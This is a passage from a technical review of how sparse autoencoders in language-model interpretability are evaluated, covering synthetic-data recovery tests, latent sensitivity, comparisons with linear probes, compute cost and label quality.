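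### Synthetic data with a known answer

Synthetic data, where the features are known, can show whether the procedure gives the right result. The results so far suggest that reconstruction is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained four types of SAE with the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none, and in the BatchTopK SAE only three features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. When frequencies varied widely, as they do in text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common features.

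*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, September 2026) found an even larger gap. Plascencia used 256 features in 64 dimensions, with some features nested in others, and trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty across ten combinations of nesting, penalty and width. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered all the features, and none had a latent that met his definition of two merged features. The typical feature's best match had a similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 required for recovery. Another 3,300 SAEs trained with a more common method gave the same result, though a third of them had only 128 latents and couldn't have recovered all 256 features.

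The SAEs weren't very sparse, which probably explains much of this. On average, about four to eight features were present, but 75 to 123 latents were active. An activation vector with 64 entries is easy to rebuild from more than 64 latents, whatever their directions. SAEs for Gemma-2-2B usually have far fewer active latents than the model's 2,304 dimensions, so the failure may not carry over to them. It still shows that low error is evidence of recovery only if the code is also sparse. Plascencia tested only one simple architecture, and full recovery is a strict standard, but even individual matches were rare, at 0.42% of the possible total.

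*SynthSAEBench* offers a more realistic check. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs using matching pursuit reconstructed its data better by exploiting interference between features, without learning the features themselves. A researcher could define a synthetic "L" as either of two known features, run the grid on it, and see whether the verdict is a split.

### Finding gaps without a label

The absorption test needs labeled data because it uses a probe. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, look for missed cases without labels. They show a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and ask it to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

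In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, 82 of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The generated passages were mostly good. People compared 62 passages that failed to activate a latent with that latent's real examples and rated 79% "indistinguishable", against 83% for passages that did activate it. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider.

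The true share of insensitive latents could be higher or lower, because Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the latents in the widest SAEs. Some fired too rarely to supply 15 examples, and others stopped firing when the team shortened the passages.

Ten passages are also too few to reveal rare gaps. If a latent misses 4% of the words its label covers, there is about a two-thirds chance that all ten will activate it. The test can also miss a split. If the first L latent fires only on lower-case words, the language model will probably write more lower-case words, and the latent will score well despite its 56% recall. Sensitivity is most useful for latents without a probe, where it can at least expose large gaps.

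### Whether latents beat simple probes

If SAEs divide activations into the concepts a model uses, their latents should make good inputs for a classifier, particularly when labels are few or unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this on 113 datasets, using Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, by comparing classifiers trained on selected latents with ordinary methods trained on the raw activations. The conditions included scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test text that differed from the training text.

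Latents gave no consistent advantage in any setting, and beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of datasets. Using each latent's highest value over the whole passage, instead of its value on the last token, raised this to 19.6%. But it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary methods could also use the whole passage. An earlier positive result may have depended on a similarly weak baseline.

Testing a concept in a second language can reveal failures that a grid of SAEs trained on the same text might miss, even with different seeds. A latent for "living room" classified English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one.) On French translations, the AUC was 0.64 because the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

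Later results are largely similar. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), classifiers on SAE latents and on raw activations both scored 92.21. Computing the best sparse code separately for each input, without an encoder, did better on six of eight datasets, but by only 0.2 points on average. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that clearly beat other SAEs on SAEBench's probing tasks but improved only marginally on the 113 datasets. The pattern also appears outside language. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe predicted errors in the reconstructed angle with an AUC of 0.925, while no single latent passed validation for that task.

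Someone who already has labels for L-words should therefore use a probe to detect them. This isn't an argument against using SAEs to find concepts that nobody has labelled, because a probe can't find those.

### Cost and the choice of standard

Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor for each SAE. At that rate, 45 SAEs would take 540 hours on a single processor, more than three weeks, not counting controls. On *SynthSAEBench*, 45 SAEs take 11 to 15 hours on a newer processor. The same 45 SAEs can be used to test all 26 letters and any other labeled concept, so the computing time per concept falls quickly as more concepts are tested.

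Concepts without labels are harder to test, because recall can't be measured until someone decides which cases should count. A definition based on the examples that activate a latent may leave out the same cases the latent misses.

The labels used as the standard can also be wrong, especially for grammar, which is less clear-cut than whether "lion" starts with L. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* examined a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Native speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels in an earlier check, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25%. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of its apparent mistakes were ungrammatical sentences labelled as grammatical. Where the vote contradicted the label, the latent agreed with the vote more often than a probe trained on the original labels did. Scoring a grid against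 those labels would therefore count some of the latent's correct answers as errors.
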